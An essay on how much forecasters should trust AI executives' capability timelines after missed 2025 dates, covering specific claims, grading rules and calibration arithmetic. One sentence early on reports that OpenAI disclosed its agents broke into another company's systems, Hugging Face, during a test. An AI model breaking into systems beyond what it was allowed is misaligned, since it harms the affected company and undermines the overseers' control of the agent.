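# How much weight forecasters should give AI executives' timelines after the missed dates of 2025 and 2026

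## The question and the dates now on the table

Executives of AI companies often make timeline claims, which are public statements that an AI capability will or may exist by a certain date. Some of the capabilities they predicted for 2025 and 2026 did not arrive on time, and the same executives now give dates between 2027 and 2030.

Two claims by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, show the difficulty. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). On 31 August 2026 he wrote on X that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) quotes the post in full.

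On most readings of Musk's words, no such system had arrived by the end of 2025. Should the first claim lower a forecaster's belief in the second, and by how much? Ignoring the first claim would seem careless, since the same person made both claims about nearly the same subject. Dismissing the second entirely would also seem careless, since a date that was silly in one year can be reasonable two years later. Musk wrote the August post in a conversation about AI agents that may have learned to exploit serious software flaws by themselves, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

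In 2024 Musk's deadline was almost 21 months away, and in 2026 it was 16 months away. Nearly 29 months passed between the two statements, and he pushed the deadline back by 24 months. The comparison is rough, because "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital" are different standards, and because he was loose about the first date. In the 2024 interview he also said "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE (2024), which would extend the deadline into April 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that such an AI might exist by the end of that year and "No later than next year", as ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* (2026) quotes him.

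### Claims still open in December 2026

Musk is one of several executives whose predicted dates have not yet passed. Six claims follow in order of deadline. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loose term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

| Speaker | Date of claim | Wording | Deadline | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI doing most software engineering "might be 6 to 12 months away" | July 2026 to January 2027 | None |
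| Anthropic, maker of the Claude models | March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | None |
| Elon Musk | 31 August 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | None |
| OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | September 2026 | An "automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | None (a goal) |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor | End of 2028 | Roughly 60% |
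| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years; "It's soon" | October 2028 to October 2029 | None |

Musk loosened his date within a month of giving it. In late September, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, he wrote that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, in 2028. This pushed his date back by up to a year and widened the claim from digital work to every field. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, and Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, both report the remark. Then on 22 November he announced that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post that Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* (2026) reproduces. A few days later he was predicting it again, writing that superintelligence and robots "will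 vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity", but he gave no date, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

Of all these, the August post is the best one to hold him to, since it has both a date and a scope. But the word "anything" makes the claim hard to satisfy. On a strict reading, it would be false if people still beat machines at even one digital task on 31 December 2027.

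Amodei hedged more. According to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026), a forum post from the same month, he described at Davos a model doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end". The near end of his range passed in July 2026, but the far end is January 2027, and a claim should be judged only after its full stated deadline has passed. Anthropic's window for "powerful AI" opens at about the same time. The company gave that window in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, where "powerful AI" meant systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which goes well beyond software engineering.

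OpenAI's date is a goal. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that the company hopes to have a more capable "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A goal differs from a forecast because the people who set it can put more money and computing power behind it, or drop it. It may also express ambition more than expectation. A manager who thinks a project has a 40% chance of finishing by March may still reasonably set March as the target.

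Hassabis's date is also hard to interpret because it comes from a paraphrase. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a syndicated profile from the Wall Street Journal's magazine, the interviewer writes that he expects AGI within two to three years, but quotes him saying only "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The paraphrase is probably accurate, since a journalist on that beat is unlikely to invent a number, but it doesn't show whether he meant a median, a best guess or the early end of a range. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) converts the two to three years to 2028 or 2029. Over 2026 his date has moved closer, while Musk's has moved further away. In August Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairman of DeepMind,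 as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) notes.

Of the six, only Clark gave probabilities. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI that builds its successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He therefore leaves about a 40% chance that such a system arrives later or never. If none exists when 2029 begins, that will be an outcome he considered only somewhat less likely than not.

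Many other statements sound like timeline claims but are too vague for the table. Business Standard (2026) reports that in December 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at an Amazon conference that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed". He gave a date but named no capability, so no one could say on that date whether he had been right.

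### How forecasters judge a claim

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event and a date, such as a 60% chance of a self-building AI by the end of 2028. Most executives use words instead. Musk's "probably" of April 2024 could mean 55% or 90%, and missing the date is much more surprising if he meant 90%. He did once give a number, in October 2025, when he put the chance that xAI's model Grok 5 would become the first AGI at 10%, according to Sherwood News (2026). If Grok 5 turns out to be an ordinary improvement on Grok 4, that won't count against him, because his forecast made that by far the likelier result.

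Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated rule, whether it came true. The rule has to be set beforehand, or people will argue about what counts when the date arrives. Musk's November post, a reaction to news that an Anthropic researcher working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows the problem. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and long-standing sceptic about current systems, answered that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, and that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes the exchange and adds that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post. LeCun and Musk could agree about every fact here and still disagree about superintelligence. LeCun's objection is also much weaker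 against the August claim, which excludes physical work.

A good rule for deciding when AGI has arrived is hard to write. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, resolves its AGI question by four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of what several groups expect, finds these conditions too strict because they demand robotic skills, where progress lags, and too lax because they don't test whether an AI can work independently over long periods. An AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Hassabis has proposed a different test, described in Exame, of whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from only the knowledge available in 1901. That test would be difficult to pass by accident, but somebody would have to build a training set with nothing from after 1901.

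A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. One event provides almost no evidence of calibration, and even ten provide little. If a perfectly calibrated executive made ten independent claims at 60% each, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that four or fewer came true. Executives rarely make ten comparable claims and rarely give numbers, which is a large part of why people argue about their records from anecdotes.

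Weight is the share that a source gets when a forecaster combines several forecasts into one. If an executive gives an event 80% and a panel of outside forecasters gives it 30%, equal weights produce 55%, and a weight of one fifth on the executive produces 40%. In the 80,000 Hours comparison, company leaders as of January 2025 put a 25% chance on AGI by 2026. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records on political questions, had put a 25% chance on AGI by 2047 or 2048. The two groups used different definitions and answered more than two years apart, so some of the gap is not real disagreement, but a forecast that combines them will still depend mostly on the weights. Date correction is a separate step that shifts a source's dates by its usual error, for instance reading "end of 2027" as the end of 2029, without changing the source's weight.

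These are all statements by people, so an independent measure of what AI systems can do is useful alongside them. The best known is the time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in California. METR gives an AI system tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. AI systems usually succeed at tasks that take a person minutes and fail more often as the tasks grow to hours. METR fits a curve through the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a 12-hour horizon completes half the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the system itself works on them. Since it fails the other half, the horizon doesn't show that the system is reliable at tasks of that length.

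The firm figure to work with is a time horizon of about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because too few of them are long enough. The best systems therefore have time horizons above 12 hours, but METR's present tasks can't show how far above.

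Results on a company's own work look more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that its agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and the tasks differ from METR's, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, a 50% point of a few hours on real research work is well short of 12 hours, and it is the more relevant figure for a claim about an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the success rates for both task lengths at least doubled in seven months, so these results are no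 reason to dismiss a date sixteen months away.

### Three answers

People who look at the missed dates tend to settle on one of three policies. The first is to ignore executives because they are selected for optimism and have investors to impress. 80,000 Hours calls the leaders' forecasts "easy to dismiss" for this reason, though it does not dismiss them. The second is to discount their dates and keep the rest of what they say, because, as Webmatrices argues, technology leaders often get the direction right and the timing wrong. The third is to keep listening because executives see more than outsiders do. 80,000 Hours takes this view, crediting company leaders with "the most visibility into the capabilities of next-generation systems". It more or less holds the second view too, since it expects progress to be slower than they say, "but maybe only by a few years". A few years is a long time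 when the deadlines are this close. Adding three years to Musk's August date gives the end of 2030, and the same correction would have moved his 2024 claim to the end of 2028, which has not come yet.

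## What counts as a miss

A timeline claim is a miss if what it predicted has not happened by its stated deadline, under an explicit interpretation of its wording. The interpretation has to be explicit because executives tend to make these claims in interviews, and spoken sentences often have more than one sensible meaning. The same claim can be a clear miss under one meaning and nearly a hit under another.

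### Forecasts, possibilities, goals and claims about one company

In March 2025 Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted when AI would be writing 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In the next sentence he said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first statement is a forecast because he said he expected it to happen, while he described the second only as possible.

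News reports often don't distinguish between the two. Business Insider's story led with the twelve-month remark and said that AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*, 2026). The word "could" is accurate, but people drop it in retelling, and many now remember the remark as something Amodei expected.

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is a miss if it doesn't happen by then. But someone who says it may rain tomorrow has made no mistake if the day stays dry. Still, a chief executive who announces that something may happen within a year presumably puts the chance well above one in a hundred, and if a long series of such statements all came to nothing, he was probably overestimating the chances. A single "may" that comes to nothing should be recorded as "did not happen", not as a miss.

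A goal, such as OpenAI's date of March 2028, may express ambition more than expectation, so a missed one belongs in the record as a missed goal, not as a failed forecast.

Claims about the speaker's own company are the hardest to check, because outsiders usually depend on the company for the figures. They can also be true at that company and false everywhere else. The problem is worse when a speaker makes a general forecast and later defends it as a claim about his own company, as Amodei did with his forecast about code, because the narrower claim is easier to satisfy.

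### The claim that AI would write 90% of code

Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked Amodei whether AI would let people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei used programming as his example because AI was advancing fastest there. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", but didn't name a company. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, so he didn't claim that 90% of their work would vanish. He gave no probability for this forecast. A few minutes earlier, he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within two to four years.

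The six months ended in September 2025, and if "the code" means code in general, the forecast failed badly. That month, for The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, two reporters asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the software customers use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the firmer figures are also low. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, cites Microsoft's April 2025 estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and a study in *Science* that attributed to AI about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The study came out in January 2026, so it counted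 code written earlier. Even if the true share had doubled by September 2025, it would have been far below 90%.

The narrow reading limits the claim to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged it on those terms in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) and called this the charitable interpretation. A commenter on another review disputed that it was charitable, arguing that AI should write a larger share of the code at firms producing routine software than at a company building something new. That was a reasonable expectation, but the published figures showed the opposite, with Anthropic far ahead of Microsoft.

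Greenblatt counted the kind of code that Anthropic's staff write or might otherwise have written, mainly code merged into a shared code base that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. He left out synthetic training data, code that models produce while in training, and probably single-use scripts. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing people write. By that rule, he estimated, Claude was writing about 50% of the code across the company. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If he had counted all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts, the share was probably nearer 90% than 50%, though he thought this hard to measure. He relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so his 50% estimate could be off by a fair amount, but it would have to be 40 percentage points too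 low to change the verdict.

In October 2025, in a public conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei acknowledged that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this held on many teams, but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported "many teams" as "most teams". Greenblatt doesn't blame journalists for such reports, because Amodei never clearly withdrew the stronger statement. A month before the Benioff conversation, Amodei had given the share as "70, 80, 90%". The lower end of that range would make the forecast false even at Anthropic.

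The claim shrank twice, first from code in general to the code of Anthropic and some of its customers, and then to the code of many teams. Each smaller claim may well have been true. But a rule written in March 2025 for judging the claim would have had to use its original wording, which nobody would have taken to mean "on many teams at one company".

Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast of three to six months as a best guess of about four and a half, with roughly a 65% chance of success within six, so a miss was not very surprising. Greenblatt himself expected a reasonable version of the milestone to take 9 to 15 months from the claim. He estimated that he would have won a modest "little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. Amodei's failure to admit the error troubled him more than the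 error itself.

Since then Anthropic and its staff have reported the share several more times. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, Claude Code, gave one figure in a post on X, and a company spokesperson gave a lower one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful count in June 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) both describe the latest figure, from the company's filing for a stock market listing.

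| Month | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Outside estimate by Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across the company, no rule given | Cherny, in Nolan |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code across the company, no rule given | Spokesperson, in Nolan |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude | Anthropic |
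| September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the code base, undefined | Stock market filing, in Infobae |

A footnote in Anthropic's June essay explains part of the spread. When the company's leaders say 90% or more, they include scripts and experimental code, while the figure for May covers only lines merged to production. Greenblatt drew the same distinction eight months earlier. The essay also calls the May figure conservative, because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote and the untraced code includes some that other software generated and no human typed. The true share for May may therefore have been close to 90% already. The September figure is higher but less precise. Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution as a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that the number comes from internal records that no third party has verified.

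On the narrow reading, the forecast was a miss in September 2025, and what it described probably happened in the first nine months of 2026. It took at most 18 months, three times what Amodei had allowed. The company's own count for May, 14 months after the claim, also fits Greenblatt's estimate of 9 to 15 months fairly well.

The broad reading has become harder to judge with time, because AI changes the total amount of code as well as its own share of it. A year after Amodei made the prediction, Daring Fireball concluded that he "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might by then be writing 90% or more of all new lines. It offered no measurement, but argued that people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers keep typing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new tools and tests, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of theirs.

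A share of AI-written code above 90% does not establish that engineers type less. According to Anthropic's filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would account for about 2% of that. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review, so they surely do type less, but the share alone could not show it. The share is also hard to convert into productivity. In October 2025 Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported Amodei as saying that teams were roughly ten times as productive.

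Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, marked Amodei's forecast about AI-written code "False in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. The verdict is right for September 2025, but the reason seems doubtful. Amodei spoke of AI writing the code and listed separately what programmers would still do, so he probably did mean something like lines of code. That is a poor measure, but the forecast failed because its date was wrong.

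His twelve-month remark came due in March 2026. By then Cherny and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, had both said they no longer wrote any code by hand, though AI was still far from writing "essentially all" code in general. Because the remark was only about what "may" happen, it doesn't count as a miss. It seems a fair description of something that was possible and that a few people at the AI companies had already reached.

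### Musk, Altman and OpenAI

Elon Musk forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The natural reading is that one system would beat the best person at any mental task, and on that reading the forecast clearly failed. AI fell short even in mathematics, one of its strongest subjects that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's best system scored 35 points out of 42 at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The cutoff for a gold medal was also 35, so every teenager who won gold did at least as well. The forecast also failed on his looser wording, with its later deadline of April 2026, because AI systems then still failed at plenty of office work that competent people finish.

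On a looser reading, an AI is smarter than any one person because no person knows as much about as many subjects. AI may have met that standard before Musk spoke, which makes the claim useless as a forecast on this reading. Taylor marked the claim "Mostly false" and noted that AI is hard to evaluate because its abilities are jagged, very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. The claim should count as a miss, though by saying "probably" Musk admitted some chance that he would be wrong.

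In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", without the "may", and marks it as missed. Taken as a forecast, it did fail for most companies, since nothing suggests that agents had materially changed their output by December. But Altman wrote of the first agents. According to Anthropic, the amount of code its engineers merged had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for people to copy. A reader who asks only for the first agents and the first companies could reasonably call the claim a hit. "Missed" is too harsh for a claim that said "may" and came partly true at companies that sell agents.

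OpenAI appears to have met its goal of an automated AI research intern. In October 2025 Altman announced an internal goal of having one by September 2026, and warned that the company might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. By an intern it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work.

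OpenAI's figures for the following month, described earlier, show that its agents, working alone, finished 35% of research tasks that take a human four to eight hours. That sounds some way short of an intern who can handle tasks of several days. Both statements can be true, because an intern gets help, but then the verdict depends on how much help OpenAI allowed. An outside grader would want the list of tasks, the success rate that OpenAI required and a record of each time a person stepped in. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing success rates by task length, including unflattering ones, which is more than Anthropic had done when Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true". For now the fair entry is "goal met, by the company's own count", which forecasters should treat as a weaker hit than a medal from an independently judged contest.

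### When a speaker declares the claim met

A vague claim can also be too easy to fulfill. On 22 November 2026, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, based on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista reports that he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. Even if the proof holds up, it is evidence only of mathematical ability, and a mathematician was involved in producing it.

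In his reply, Yann LeCun pointed to cars and robots and added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a critic who answered him that superhuman self-driving cars were already taking customers and that it didn't matter whether they met the industry's definition of full autonomy. Musk, LeCun and this critic each used a different test, and NDTV notes that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence.

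In 2025 Musk predicted digital superintelligence for that year or "next year for sure", and defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", in a statement quoted in Taylor's review. By that definition LeCun has the stronger argument. Many people still drive in conditions that machines can't handle, and Musk's November post gave no evidence that AI now beats the best person at every task. The deadline for the 2025 prediction is 31 December 2026. Anyone who takes the November post at face value will score the prediction as a hit, five weeks early, but anyone who applies Musk's own definition will very probably score it as a miss.

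Two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, avoided this problem by betting on whether an AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger gives the conditions it applied: the developers had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to reach the gold cutoff under competition conditions. The 35 points settled the bet. The result is little evidence of whether AI is generally intelligent, but because the question was so narrow, the two men didn't need to agree about general intelligence to know who had won.

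### Who grades, and by what rule

The two public scorecards agree that Amodei and Musk missed, but they reach their verdicts in quite different ways.

Taylor's review is one person's judgement, and Taylor calls the list of predictions a convenience sample. Taylor warns that the list will lean towards overestimates, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Taylor also graded a personal prediction, which had underrated AI, and marked it false. Each claim gets a verdict and usually a sentence of explanation, but no written rule for deciding it. The verdicts can, however, be more specific than true or false. A prediction about small models that came true a quarter late is marked "False, but close", and Amodei's claim is marked "False in the relevant sense", which implies that the claim can be read in another sense.

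AI Forecast Ledger is more formal. It states a rule for each claim, attaches dated evidence with archived copies, and keeps a public log of changes. Two language models then check each verdict blind, presumably without seeing the site's own answer. For the entries on the Olympiad and on Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, the models were DeepSeek V4 and Grok. Grok is an odd choice because Musk's company xAI makes it and the site also grades Musk. As of August 2026 the site had settled five of its twelve forecasts and found one hit, which is far too small a sample for ranking forecasters.

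The Hinton entry also shows that a strict written rule can test the wrong thing. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Under the Ledger's rule, the forecast was correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it is marked as missed because their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton made a claim about ability and drew advice about jobs from it. Software could become better than radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them, because demand for scans was growing or because the law required a doctor's signature. The shortage of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but their number doesn't show whether software had overtaken them by 2021. Altman's claim about agents also involves both ability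 and economic effects, and a grader who looks only at employment or company output will mark it down for the effects, which come more slowly.

The log for the Hinton entry begins on 24 June 2026, five years after the forecast fell due. The site withdrew its first verdict the next day to grade the claim again, and published the present one on 2 July. The site is more open about its grading than most commentary is. But whoever wrote the rule already knew the outcome, and when a claim is loosely worded it is easy to choose, without meaning to, the rule that gives the expected answer. Greenblatt's review has a milder form of the same weakness, since by his own account he had predicted that Amodei's forecast would fail. He guarded against this by using the reading most favourable to Amodei and by publishing what he would count, which let readers compare his estimate with Anthropic's own figure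 when it appeared the following June.

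## What a few early misses can show

Even when graders agree on every verdict, they have very few to work with. AI Forecast Ledger lists three claims by heads of AI companies as missed, all with 2025 deadlines: Amodei's on code, Musk's on an AI smarter than any human, and Altman's on agents in the workforce. The third verdict is too harsh because Altman said "may". If we assume for now that all three stand, how much they count against the speakers depends largely on how likely the speakers thought their claims were, and none of them gave a probability.

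### The weight of three misses

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose three executives each make an independent claim they consider 70% likely, and all three claims fail. If the executives are well calibrated, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they are overconfident and such claims come true only 20% of the time, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Dividing 51.2 by 2.7 gives about 19, so the misses favour this degree of overconfidence over good calibration by about 19 to 1.

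A forecaster multiplies their prior odds by the ratio to get their new odds. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely ends up at 19 to 1 in favor of overconfidence, or 95%. Someone who gave overconfidence one chance in five starts at odds of 1 to 4 and ends up at 19 to 4, or 83%.

If the executives had said "may" and meant 30%, well-calibrated speakers would see all three claims fail 34.3% of the time, and the ratio would drop to 1.5.

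| Probability the speakers meant | Chance of three misses if they are calibrated | Likelihood ratio for a true rate of 20% | Belief in the 20% rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 512 | 99.8% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 19 | 95% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 1.5 | 60% |

The events are the same in every row, and only the speakers' unstated probabilities change. In the bottom row, the two hypotheses, 30% and 20%, are so close that no short record could show which is correct.

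The actual claims varied in strength. Ryan Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast as meaning about 65% likely, Musk's "probably" might mean 70%, and Altman's "may" might mean 30%. If those probabilities were calibrated, all three claims would miss about 7% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. Dropping Altman's claim lowers the ratio only to 6. If these readings of the words are roughly right, a ratio of 6 or 7 would move a forecaster from even odds to about 86% or 87% confidence that these claims come true far less often than their wording suggests.

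The 20% figure was also only an assumption. If overconfident executives' claims came true half the time, three misses at a stated 70% would favour overconfidence over good calibration by 4.6 to 1, which is still decent evidence. So a short run of misses is better evidence that a source is overconfident than of how overconfident it is.

One simple way to estimate the true rate is to assume, before any claim falls due, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior). Laplace's rule then estimates the rate as the number of hits plus one, divided by the number of claims plus two. No hits in three claims gives 1/5, or 20%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 53%. (The bound is one minus the fourth root of 0.05.) A source that is right half the time is therefore still just below that bound. After ten straight misses, the estimate would be 8% and the upper bound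 24%.

Tom Davidson, who worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distrusts the rule. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* points out that applying it to AGI implies researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year of trying, and that it would give the same chance to building a ladder to the moon. Applied to executives, the rule starts from the assumption that half their claims come true, whether the claims are about code or superintelligence. That assumption would hardly affect an estimate based on hundreds of claims, but it accounts for much of an estimate based on three.

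### Why the cases are fewer than they look

All of this arithmetic treats the claims as independent, but they aren't, partly because the same person often makes nearly the same claim twice. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a compiled timeline running from 1950 to 2025, has six entries for Musk. One is a 2020 statement that AI would be "vastly smarter" within five years, and another is the claim that it would be smarter than any human in 2025. These have the same deadline, so once the second failed, the first was almost bound to fail too. Two more entries, a million robotaxis for 2020 and hands-free driving by 2020, both depended on Tesla getting the same software to work. The six misses are probably closer to four independent ones.

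Keenable evidently saw the difficulty, since it published the list in two versions. One counts every statement and has 44 failed predictions. The other counts only one prediction per person and has 29, about a third fewer.

Claims by different people can also depend on a single assumption. Greenblatt later wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that at the beginning of 2025 there were "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress that year, above all on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The arguments were that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They did, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but no very large jump followed. Amodei's forecast about code and Altman's claim about agents both date from early 2025 and concern software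 that works by itself. Neither man said he was counting on such a jump, but their expectations probably had something in common.

In the extreme case, three claims rest entirely on one assumption and so come true or fail together. If calibrated speakers consider the assumption 70% likely, the chance of three misses is 30%, the same as the chance of one. For overconfident speakers, it is 80%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7, compared with 19 if the claims were independent. The ratio for the 2025 claims is presumably somewhere between the two.

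Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the loss can be large. If several sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, three of them are worth 1.5 independent sources, and a hundred are worth slightly less than 2. The calculation applies to numerical estimates, so it doesn't carry over exactly to hits and misses, but a forecaster who hears similar dates from a dozen AI executives should not count them as a dozen independent opinions.

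How much the early misses reveal about later dates depends on why the claims failed. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to go into AI, and still more likely to work on AGI, according to *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts. If that lasting optimism made the 2025 claims wrong, the misses are good evidence about the whole group but poor evidence for ranking one executive below another, and a forecaster should expect the same error in the dates for 2027 and 2028. If the claims failed because of a single wrong guess about reinforcement learning in 2025, the misses are less relevant to the new dates, which depend on other guesses. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

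### Lists that contain only misses

Keenable's timeline includes a claim about AI or automation only if a named and notable person made it, it could prove false, its deadline had passed by 28 August 2026, and a later assessment found that it had failed. The compilers acknowledge that the list isn't a census and that several entries are doubtful. One is David Levy, a chess player who won his bet that no computer would beat him by 1978 but is included because he lost later extensions of it. Another is Marc Benioff's figure of a billion AI agents, which was a corporate goal.

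Even if every entry were beyond dispute, the list couldn't show how accurate anyone is, because it doesn't include the total number of predictions each person made. Musk's six misses would mean he was right a quarter of the time if he had made eight predictions, but nine times out of ten if he had made sixty. Someone who constantly makes predictions will build up a long list of misses even with a respectable hit rate.

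The list also makes nearly all errors look like optimism. Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view of computer chess in the 1960s and the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that the deep learning era would end by 2020. Some of that imbalance is surely real, but some of it comes from how people make and record predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates reach the record more often than late ones. People who expect a development soon worry and talk about it more. Someone writing a book about 2050 who doesn't expect the development by then will probably leave it out.

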